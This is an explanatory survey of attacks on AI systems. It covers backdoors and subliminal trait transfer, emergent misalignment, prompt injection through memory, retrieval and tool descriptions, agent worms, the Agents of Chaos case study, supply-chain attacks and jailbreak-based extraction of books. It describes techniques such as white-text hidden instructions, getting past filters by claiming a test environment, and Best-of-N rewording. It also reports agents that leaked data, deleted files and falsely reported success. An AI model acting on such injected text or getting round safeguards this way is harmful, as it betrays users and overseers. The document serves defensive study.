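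The numbers carry a signal that people can't see. At a few positions, the most likely digit differs between a teacher told to love wolves and a teacher with another trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hiding these positions from the student removed most of the effect. The teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity, and the student learns a similar shift in order to reproduce the digits. The same review mentions that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student, so filtering the data for suspicious content would not be enough to stop them.

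Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights *W*₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*.

Here *A* and *B* are small matrices, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and vanished when all the weights were trained. Leaving out the system prompt at test time reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%.

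But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method, though *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the service as training all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences failed to pass between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After training with an OLMo teacher that loved tigers, for example, the Qwen student chose tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4%. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through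 Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, data, size and architecture separately and reports that teacher and student need not share any of them. If others confirm this, choosing an unrelated teacher will not be a dependable safeguard.

Testing a student model only for its teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the original one.

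### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the models seem to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

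Later studies found the effect in some models but not in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it with GPT-4o on all six of its tests, but found it consistently in only two of 12 models with public weights. Both were very large (671 billion and 235 billion parameters). Models that initially behaved better deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), though according to the paper they may simply react more strongly to any fine-tuning.

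*Persona-Model Collapse* compared the effects of training on insecure code and training on secure code in four large models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. Each model was asked eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. In all four, answers became less aligned after training on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies widely from question to question, so a developer who asks only a few questions may miss it.

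### Triggers that no training example shows

A model can also connect a trigger with a behaviour even if its training data never paired the two. Hu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter agent, after its first round of clean training, on file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. The backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with these new paths and 92.2% of prompts with familiar ones, so the model had learned a general pattern. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training texts so that a model learned a fixed response to a secret prompt that appeared nowhere in the data, which means that searching the data for the trigger would find nothing.

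*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions, so a developer who ran only those would have concluded that the repair had worked. But when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, substantial misalignment returned on two of them. Nobody had chosen coding as a trigger. The insecure code examples contained no hostile answers to general questions, so the model must have inferred the connection itself.

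## Attacks through an agent's memory, tools and fellow agents

An attacker can influence an agent for weeks without altering the model's weights. Many agents now keep notes between conversations, search large document collections, call tools that other companies maintain and exchange messages with other agents. The notes, documents, tool outputs and messages all reach the model as text in its prompt. An instruction that an attacker inserts once can therefore reappear in later conversations, reach other agents and trigger actions with the user's permissions.

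### Three conditions for stealing data

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three, because it reads an inbox that strangers can write to and it can send mail. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a proposal never to let an agent have all three at once. A developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, limit which parts of the inbox it can open, or let it write only to approved addresses, but each restriction would make the assistant less useful.

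Meta published a related rule in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so Meta's rule covers an injected instruction to delete the inbox, which falls outside his three conditions because it sends nothing out.

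Either rule can fail if a developer checks each session separately, because memory can carry text between sessions. Suppose one session of the assistant reads strangers' mail but can't open private files or send anything, while another can do both but reads no outside text. Each session passes the check, but if they share a notebook, the first can save a stranger's text in the notes and the second can then load it into its prompt. The same can happen when an agent that reads the web passes its findings to an agent that sends mail. The rules protect users only if developers apply them jointly to all sessions and agents that share memory or exchange messages.

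### Planted documents

Many assistants answer questions from a store of documents that is far too large for a prompt, so a program has to choose which documents the model sees. A separate model converts each document *d* into a list of numbers, *E*(*d*), in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question *q*, the program converts it in the same way and computes a score for each document:

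*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*d*)‖).

It then puts the documents with the highest scores, often the top five, into the prompt. The score depends on how closely a document matches the question, not on whether the document is true or who wrote it.

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question only has to write texts that score higher for that question than the genuine ones. Adding a million documents on other subjects doesn't make this harder, because they score low. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Each of their texts combined a part that got it selected, which could be a copy of the question, with a part that supported a false answer. With five such texts per question in a store of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

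That figure applies only to questions the attacker has anticipated. Five texts about a company's refund policy won't change what an assistant says about the company's holidays. The attacker also needs a way to add documents. If the assistant searches its user's mail, the attacker can add one by sending an email, as in EchoLeak.

### False memories that outlast the message

An agent with a memory can copy a stranger's text into its own notes, where the copy remains even if the original is deleted. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant, keeps its memory in text files that the agent can edit, and it puts some of these notes back into the prompt in later sessions. Unless the program has recorded where a note came from, a line copied from a stranger's email looks like something the assistant learned from its user.

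ZombieAgent, a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT, allowed this kind of attack. ChatGPT could by then connect to services such as Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an attacker could hide instructions in an email in white text on a white background, and ChatGPT could follow them when the user asked it to read the message. Radware described four uses of the flaw: stealing data through an email, stealing data through a file that the user uploaded, storing a command in ChatGPT's memory, and using the victim's inbox to send the instructions on. The stored command made the attack last, since it could influence conversations unrelated to the original email. Radware said that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, without explaining how. TechRadar mentions no victims.

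Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how often a single email can plant a false memory in an AI agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a new session because of it. The attacker could send only one email and could not observe the victim's agent. The team trained a model to write these emails by testing its attempts on a local imitation of a typical assistant and scoring each one on whether the assistant stored the false memory without mentioning it. The trained model then wrote one email for each of 56 new test cases.

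The table compares these emails with a plain request to save the false memory silently, showing the share of test cases in which each attack met all three requirements. In a scheduled run, the agent checks the inbox on its own, while in a conversation the user has asked it to.

| Model running the agent | Plain request, scheduled run | Trained attacker, scheduled run | Trained attacker, conversation |
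|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.6% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.7% | 78.6% | 21.4% |

A test with only the plain request would have made GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 look safe. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but it did comparatively well in conversation because it tended to print its intermediate reasoning, which revealed the attack. Agents that don't show their intermediate steps are more pleasant to use, but attacks on them are harder to notice.

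The emails also worked on two other agent programs and on a different type of memory. A detector that inspects incoming mail missed about 92% of them. Another, which audits the agent's full sequence of actions, missed 93% on OpenClaw but only 40% on an agent built with Anthropic's development kit. Zhang and colleagues think the trained emails succeed because they present the false memory as authoritative information that will be useful again. A detector that looks for commands may miss such emails. Attacks on real inboxes might fail more often, because the training and test cases came from the same benchmark and the team assumed that users don't inspect their agent's memory.

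Refusing to remember anything from email would prevent this attack but make the assistant much less useful. The office assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) uses its memories to recall that a deadline has moved or who should receive a draft, and much of that information arrives by email. A developer could instead record the source of each memory and prevent those from outside senders from triggering payments or messages, much as CaMeL's labels do within a single task. False memories could still mislead the user. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, for example, describes hidden text on a web page becoming a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated work.

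### Tools that other people supply

An agent's prompt usually lists each tool's name, description and inputs. Whoever supplies a tool therefore writes part of the prompt, and the description can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. For example, the supplier of a weather tool could write in its description that the agent must send a copy of every outgoing email to a "delivery check" address. The user would normally see the tool's name in a list but not this instruction.

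In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool in an extra input. The tool's code could then have added the numbers correctly and kept the keys.

A tool that works as intended can still return hostile text, as when a search tool returns an attacker's web page. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool is dangerous both as code and as a source of injected instructions. Some developers therefore offer directories of tools they have vetted, but their approval covers only the version they checked. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites a mail tool that had 15 clean releases before its supplier added code to steal email.

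### Injections that spread between agents

If an injected instruction makes an agent send the same instruction to other agents, the attack can spread like a computer worm. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built such an attack in a laboratory in 2024 and called it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. Their email contained text that made an email assistant's model copy that text into its replies. The assistant also saved the email in its document store. When it later replied to someone else, it could retrieve the saved email and copy the text into the new reply, which carried it to the recipient's assistant.

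Whether such a worm grows depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average:

*R* = contacts reached × share whose agent reads the message and can pass it on × chance that the injection works.

An outbreak dies out if *R*, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, stays below one. Suppose an infected agent writes to 200 contacts and 5% of them have a suitable agent. At the average attack success rate in Gray Swan's competition, 3.2%, *R* would be 200 × 0.05 × 0.032 = 0.32. But attacks that had beaten the most resistant model in that competition worked on the others at least 44% of the time, which would give an *R* of at least 4.4. A worm that dies out today could also spread quickly once more people let agents answer their mail, even if the models became no easier to fool.

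Later demonstrations have used commercial products. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity showed an attack on OpenAI's browser Atlas, which has a built-in agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the web page made it open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, asking them to sign up too. The researchers got past Atlas's filters partly by telling it that it was in a test environment with fake users. The worm would spread further only if recipients asked a vulnerable agent to sign them up, so people could slow it by ignoring the message.

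Zenity also found that one agent's safeguards don't apply to another. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to do it. Rufus completed the purchase without any injected instruction. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that, of the five browser makers, only Google patched every flaw Zenity had reported to it. The others could not reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or did not consider them worth fixing.

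Morris II, ZombieAgent's propagation and the WhatsApp messages were demonstrations by researchers. They show that the individual steps work, but none of them spread by itself among strangers' agents.

### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a less controlled setting. The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, files and unrestricted command-line access, and shared Discord servers with people and other agents. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail, mostly by writing to them as other people would. The table lists eight of the paper's 11 cases.

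| What a researcher did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Asked for a whole email after the agent had refused to give the social security number in it | Sent the email with the number and bank details |
| Claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent mail | Returned 124 records, then the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher |
| Took the owner's display name and opened a new private channel | Deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access |
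| Asked it to delete an email that contained a secret | Reset its mail program and reported success, though the email was still on the provider's server |
| Told two agents to keep answering each other | Exchanged messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens |
| Sent about ten emails with 10 MB attachments | Let the mail server fill up until it stopped working, without warning the owner |
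| Kept rejecting its apologies for publishing a name | Deleted names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users |
| Posed as the owner and accused an invented person of threats | Emailed the accusation to its contacts |

Another case combined memory with spread between agents. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document stayed on a web page that the researcher could edit, so someone inspecting Ash's memory would have found only a link. He later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash should get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash to check the constitution, it tried to get them to shut down, and it also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash then sent the link to another agent without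 being asked.

Five other attempts mostly failed. One researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system update containing coded instructions for other agents to follow and pass on. The agent decoded the text and refused, and it refused again when he put the instructions in an image. In another case, an agent warned a second one that a researcher's requests followed a suspicious pattern, and the second became more cautious. Agents can evidently pass on warnings as well as attacks, but they can also repeat each other's mistakes. When a researcher emailed two agents to claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, both checked the claim by asking the supposedly compromised account.

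The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples, gave the agents more access than a careful owner would, and used an early version of the software. The agents were also less independent than the setting suggests, because scheduled tasks often failed to start and people initiated most actions. Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could prevent from structural ones. An owner could stop the impersonation on Discord by giving the agent the owner's permanent user ID, but they consider the model's inability to separate instructions from data a structural problem.

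Kodathala's analysis suggests that ordinary access control could prevent many of these failures. He classifies seven of the 11 cases as failures to check who was asking or what that person was allowed to do. He built eight attack scenarios from the study and tried them on 15 models. Among those he fully evaluated, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. He then put a separate program between the agents and their tools, which checked a cryptographic signature on each user's message and blocked any action outside that user's permissions. With this program in place, none of the attacks succeeded against any model.

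The program's designer chose the eight scenarios, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the program would handle new attacks. The principle is sound for impersonation, since an outsider can copy a display name but can't forge the signature. It helps less against the stranger's email, because the owner did ask the assistant to read the mail. An injected action therefore carries the owner's permissions, and the program blocks it only if it breaks another rule, such as a list of approved recipients.

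### Four attacks in July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI systems within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that the attacks all exposed the same flaw. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of her article, attributes the flaw to agents' access to private data, memory and outside services rather than to model errors, and connects it with Willison's three conditions.

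The security company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a user's accounts. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. It starts a task when the user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's website, but it did not check whether a person had clicked. Another extension with access to the same page could forge the click with six lines of code. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in the mode "Act without asking" it ran immediately.

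The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw on 21 May, and that the vulnerable code was still in the version Anthropic released on 7 July. Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July, although Manifold said that one line of code would reject forged clicks. The attacker can only choose among nine prompts that Anthropic wrote, so Manifold's label for the attack, indirect prompt injection, fits poorly. The attack also works whichever Claude model the user selects, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would not stop it.

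The other three attacks went through memory, training and tools. An email planted false instructions in an agent's long-term memory, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples could make a model write vulnerable code on new tasks while otherwise seeming to work normally. PromptArmor found that connectors, which link an AI system to outside services, often gain new functions through updates that the user doesn't control. The table compares the four attacks with the claim that they share a flaw.

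| Attack | What goes wrong | Does it need all three of Willison's conditions? | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged click | The extension accepts a click that no person made | No, another extension can start the reading task without any hostile text | A check on where the click came from |
| False memory | The agent stores a stranger's text as its own knowledge | No, a false memory can do harm without leaking data | A record of each memory's source, with limits on its use |
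| Poisoned model | The weights themselves produce unsafe code | No, the harm is in the code | Checks on the model's origin and on the code it writes |
| Changing connectors | The user's consent extends to functions added later | Only if someone uses them to steal data | New consent whenever functions change |

Constantin is right that access makes these attacks worse. The forged click matters because Claude can open the user's mail, and a false memory matters more when an agent can act on it. But the four attacks don't share a flaw that one repair would fix. In the forged click and the false memory, an agent uses its owner's authority for someone else, so "confused deputy" describes them better than Willison's conditions do. The term doesn't describe the poisoned model, which nobody has to trick once its training is complete. A company that removed its coding agent's access to private data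 would still receive the poisoned model's unsafe code.

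## Weak points in the software and hardware around the model

A model depends on other software to load its weights, pass it requests and carry out its tool calls. The forged clicks in Claude for Chrome exploited that software, not the model. Most flaws in this software are of types programmers have known for decades, and vendors can usually patch them. These flaws can do more damage in AI systems because the software often holds login keys for many other services.

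### Model files that run code

Many developers download a model from a public site instead of training one. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, traditionally saved a model's weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and some of these instructions call functions by name. These calls normally create arrays of numbers, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function to run operating-system commands as soon as someone loads the model.

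PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only approved functions, but CVE-2025-32434 let a specially prepared file run code even in that mode. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only the names, shapes and values of the weights, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor planted through training.

### Serving software

Companies usually run their models with serving software that answers many users' requests at once. In early 2026 the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program of this kind, published an advisory for a vulnerability, CVE-2026-22778. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses, which makes it hard for an attacker who can overwrite memory to know where to aim. When vLLM received a broken image, it returned an error message that revealed one of these addresses. According to the advisory,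 this reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from about four billion to about eight.

The attacker could then exploit a separate memory error in the software that decodes images and video to run commands on the server. This would let them read users' conversations or replace the model. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Training the model differently would not have helped, because the attack succeeded before the model produced any text.

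### Connectors to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent. A hostile server can mislead the model with a false tool description. The vulnerability CVE-2025-6514 also let such a server attack the user's computer directly.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets applications such as Claude Desktop use MCP servers on other machines. When mcp-remote connects, the server can ask for a login and send the address of the login page. On Windows, mcp-remote opened that page by passing the address through PowerShell, a command language that runs any text in parentheses after a dollar sign. A hostile server could put a command in the address, and the user's computer would run it. On macOS and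 Linux, JFrog could start programs but had little control over what they did.

JFrog rated the flaw in mcp-remote 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the program's maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. The attack worked only if the user connected to a hostile or hijacked server, or used an unencrypted connection that an attacker on the same network could alter. MITRE's official record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists no exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day JFrog published the flaw. The attack turned outside text into part of a command, as SQL injection does, and programmers can prevent it just as completely.

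### Projects that run commands when someone opens them

Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads settings from a file in the project's folder so that everyone on a team has the same configuration. Anyone who can change the project can also change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this when a developer downloads a project and starts Claude Code in it.

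They began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder, but did not mention that agreeing would run the project's hooks. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

Donenfeld and Vanunu then found a way around the warning (CVE-2025-59536). Claude Code starts a project's MCP servers by running commands listed in the project, and two settings could approve these servers in advance. Because these settings were in a project file, the attacker could approve the servers. In the researchers' test, a command ran before the user could read the warning. They reported this on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 22 September.

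The researchers also found that a project could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server (CVE-2026-21852). Claude Code then sent that server the user's API key, a password for programs, before the user had agreed to anything. An attacker could use the key to reach files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace. Anthropic's service did not allow downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it contacts any server.

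All three fixes concern consent. Claude Code can still run a project's hooks once the user agrees, and the user has to judge whether the hooks are safe. Attackers used hooks in the package attacks of 2026.

### The package attacks of 2026

Most software includes packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who publishes a new version of a popular package can reach everyone who installs the latest version.

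The LiteLLM package lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold several companies' API keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of the package that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its build system.

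PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM says they were available for only about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with that count because it would mean almost 3,000 downloads a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs fetch the latest version instead of a specified one. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

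Two worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, then spread through the registries. They stole credentials from developers' computers and build systems and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. The table's count for LiteLLM's package comes from LiteLLM, and the count for Miasma comes from Dataminr. The count for Mini Shai-Hulud comes from Mend's tracking, as reported by VentureBeat.

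| Attack | Date in 2026 | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 1 | 2 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 48 hours from 11 May | 172 | 403 |
| Miasma, first wave | 1 June | 32 | 96 |
| Miasma, second wave | 3 June | 57 | over 280 |

Mini Shai-Hulud began when 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, appeared within six minutes. It also reached packages from the AI company Mistral, according to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*. OX Security put the affected downloads at 518 million, but that figure appears to cover all downloads of the affected packages, so it measures their popularity rather than the number of infections.

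According to GitLab, the attackers combined three known types of weakness. They exploited a badly configured build process, planted files in its cache and read a publishing token from the build machine's memory. The infected packages therefore came from TanStack's real publishing system. Miasma's first wave similarly used Red Hat's system, and Microsoft (2026) found that the packages carried authentic signatures. An authentic signature shows which system built a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that system. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the campaign to a developer's credential that had been in a collection of stolen data for seven weeks.

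The worms used coding assistants to stay on a computer and spread. According to Tenable, both worms searched the developer's home directory for the settings of AI tools and added a command that ran the malware at the start of every session. Uninstalling the infected package did not remove this command.

On 3 June Miasma also reached developers without using a package at all. Attackers added the malware to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* counts more than 120 of them. In a typical case they added one malicious program and changed five other files to start it:

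- Settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, ran the program through a hook when a session began.
- A rule for the code editor Cursor told its AI agent, in plain English, to run the program as part of the project's setup.
- A task in the editor VS Code ran the program when someone opened the folder.
- The project's test command ran the program instead of any tests.

The Cursor rule is a prompt injection stored in the project, and the hooks are the feature that Donenfeld and Vanunu had described in February. SafeDep says the malware ran without further interaction once a developer opened the folder, though its *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most such tools first ask whether the developer trusts the project, and that developers click through without reading. The VS Code task and the test command needed no AI, so the attack was possible without coding assistants,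 though they widened it. Two days later, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories as the campaign reached them.

Registries can remove a malicious version within hours, but they cannot recover stolen credentials. After Mini Shai-Hulud, the software company Grafana Labs believed it had replaced every affected credential, but it had missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Cancelling a stolen token before disconnecting the infected machine can also be dangerous, because both worms could then delete the victim's files. Aikido reports that the group behind Mini Shai-Hulud published the worm's source code on 12 May, which makes copycats likely.

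PyPI recommends lock files and "cooldowns". A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package, so an install can't silently fetch a new one. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the attack because its package versions were fixed. A cooldown makes the installer ignore versions published too recently, for example within the last three days, which would have been more than enough in LiteLLM's case. Developers still need an exception for urgent security fixes. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the company was introducing a similar minimum age when Mini Shai-Hulud infected two employees' devices that did not yet have the new controls.

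### Package names that models invent

Attackers can also exploit package names that models invent. When a model writes code, it may import a package that has a plausible name but does not exist. The install command normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, the command installs the attacker's malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Unlike human misspellings of package names, these errors occur because models predict likely text, and a likely name may not belong to a real package.

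In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models with public weights. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. To exploit this, an attacker needs to predict which name a model will invent, which proved fairly easy. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had led to invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions.

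Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (Twist and colleagues, 2025) tested six later models with the kinds of requests and mistakes that developers make. A one-letter misspelling of a library's name led to an invented library in up to 26% of tasks, and models accepted a completely made-up name in up to 99%. These are the highest rates for any model and type of request, so they can't be compared with the earlier averages, but they suggest the risk depends heavily on what the user writes.

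Developers install such packages. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models had repeatedly suggested, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. People can also write the name of a nonexistent package into a project themselves. SC Media reports that an Anthropic test agent published a malicious package after its setup instructions named one that did not exist.

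No patch can completely stop a model from inventing package names. An agent can check whether a package exists before installing it, but the check passes once an attacker has registered the invented name. A cooldown, which delays the installation of newly published packages, helps only if the attacker registered the name recently. A company gets more reliable protection by letting its agents install packages only from an approved list, though someone then has to review each new package.

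### Bits that flip in graphics memory

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb neighboring rows and change a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced this effect in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the kind of graphics processor that runs many AI models.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the weight is

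(−1)^*s* · 2^(*e* − 15) · (1 + *f*/1024).

Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16 = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can dominate the output of its part of the network. The researchers flipped this bit in several image classifiers, and in the worst case one flip lowered accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider shares one between customers. The program needed no special privileges, but it had to get the victim's weights stored in one of the few vulnerable memory locations. The team found only eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the two other processors they tested.

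Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with the data so that a single flipped bit can be detected and repaired. It stopped all the flips in the experiment. The owner of an A6000 has to switch ECC on, which can slow a model by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. A software update can't change the physical effect that flips the bits, and several flips close together could in principle get past ECC. A company can deny outside attackers the access this attack needs by not sharing its graphics processors with strangers.

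## How models leak training data, conversations and their own design

A company that sells a model has to send out the model's answers, even if it keeps strangers off its graphics processors. Those answers may contain text from the training data, and their size and timing on the network can reveal what a user asked about. A large enough set of answers can also reveal part of the model's design or help a competitor train a copy. None of these leaks requires an injected instruction like the one in EchoLeak.

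### Memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if someone can learn from the model that the passage was in its training data. In extraction, an attacker prompts the model until it reproduces the passage. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. The simplest method measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on the record, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. This method makes mistakes, since a model may predict a common phrase well without having trained on that record. Learning that a record was used can be harmful by itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

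A third attack, model inversion, reconstructs what the training examples looked like. Suppose a face-recognition model reports its confidence in each name. An attacker can start with a grey picture, adjust it step by step to raise the confidence in one name, and end up with a rough likeness of that person. The developer can make this harder by returning only the name, but then users can't tell when the model is unsure.

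Text that is repeated in the training data is easier to extract because training on each copy can further raise the probability the model gives to every token in it. If each token has a 90% probability, the chance of reciting 50 tokens exactly is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it is about 60%. A few more repetitions can therefore be enough to make the model usually recite a passage it would otherwise almost never recite.

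Researchers usually test for extraction by giving a model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it produces the next 50. This rarely works on chat models, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that got around this. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it produced training text, including one exact passage of just over 4,000 characters. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, whose public weights let them control how it chose each token.

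### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the start of a book's opening passage and told it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request until one version works. If a model's continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more.

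The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The share recovered includes only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order, and the cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak tries | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
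| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

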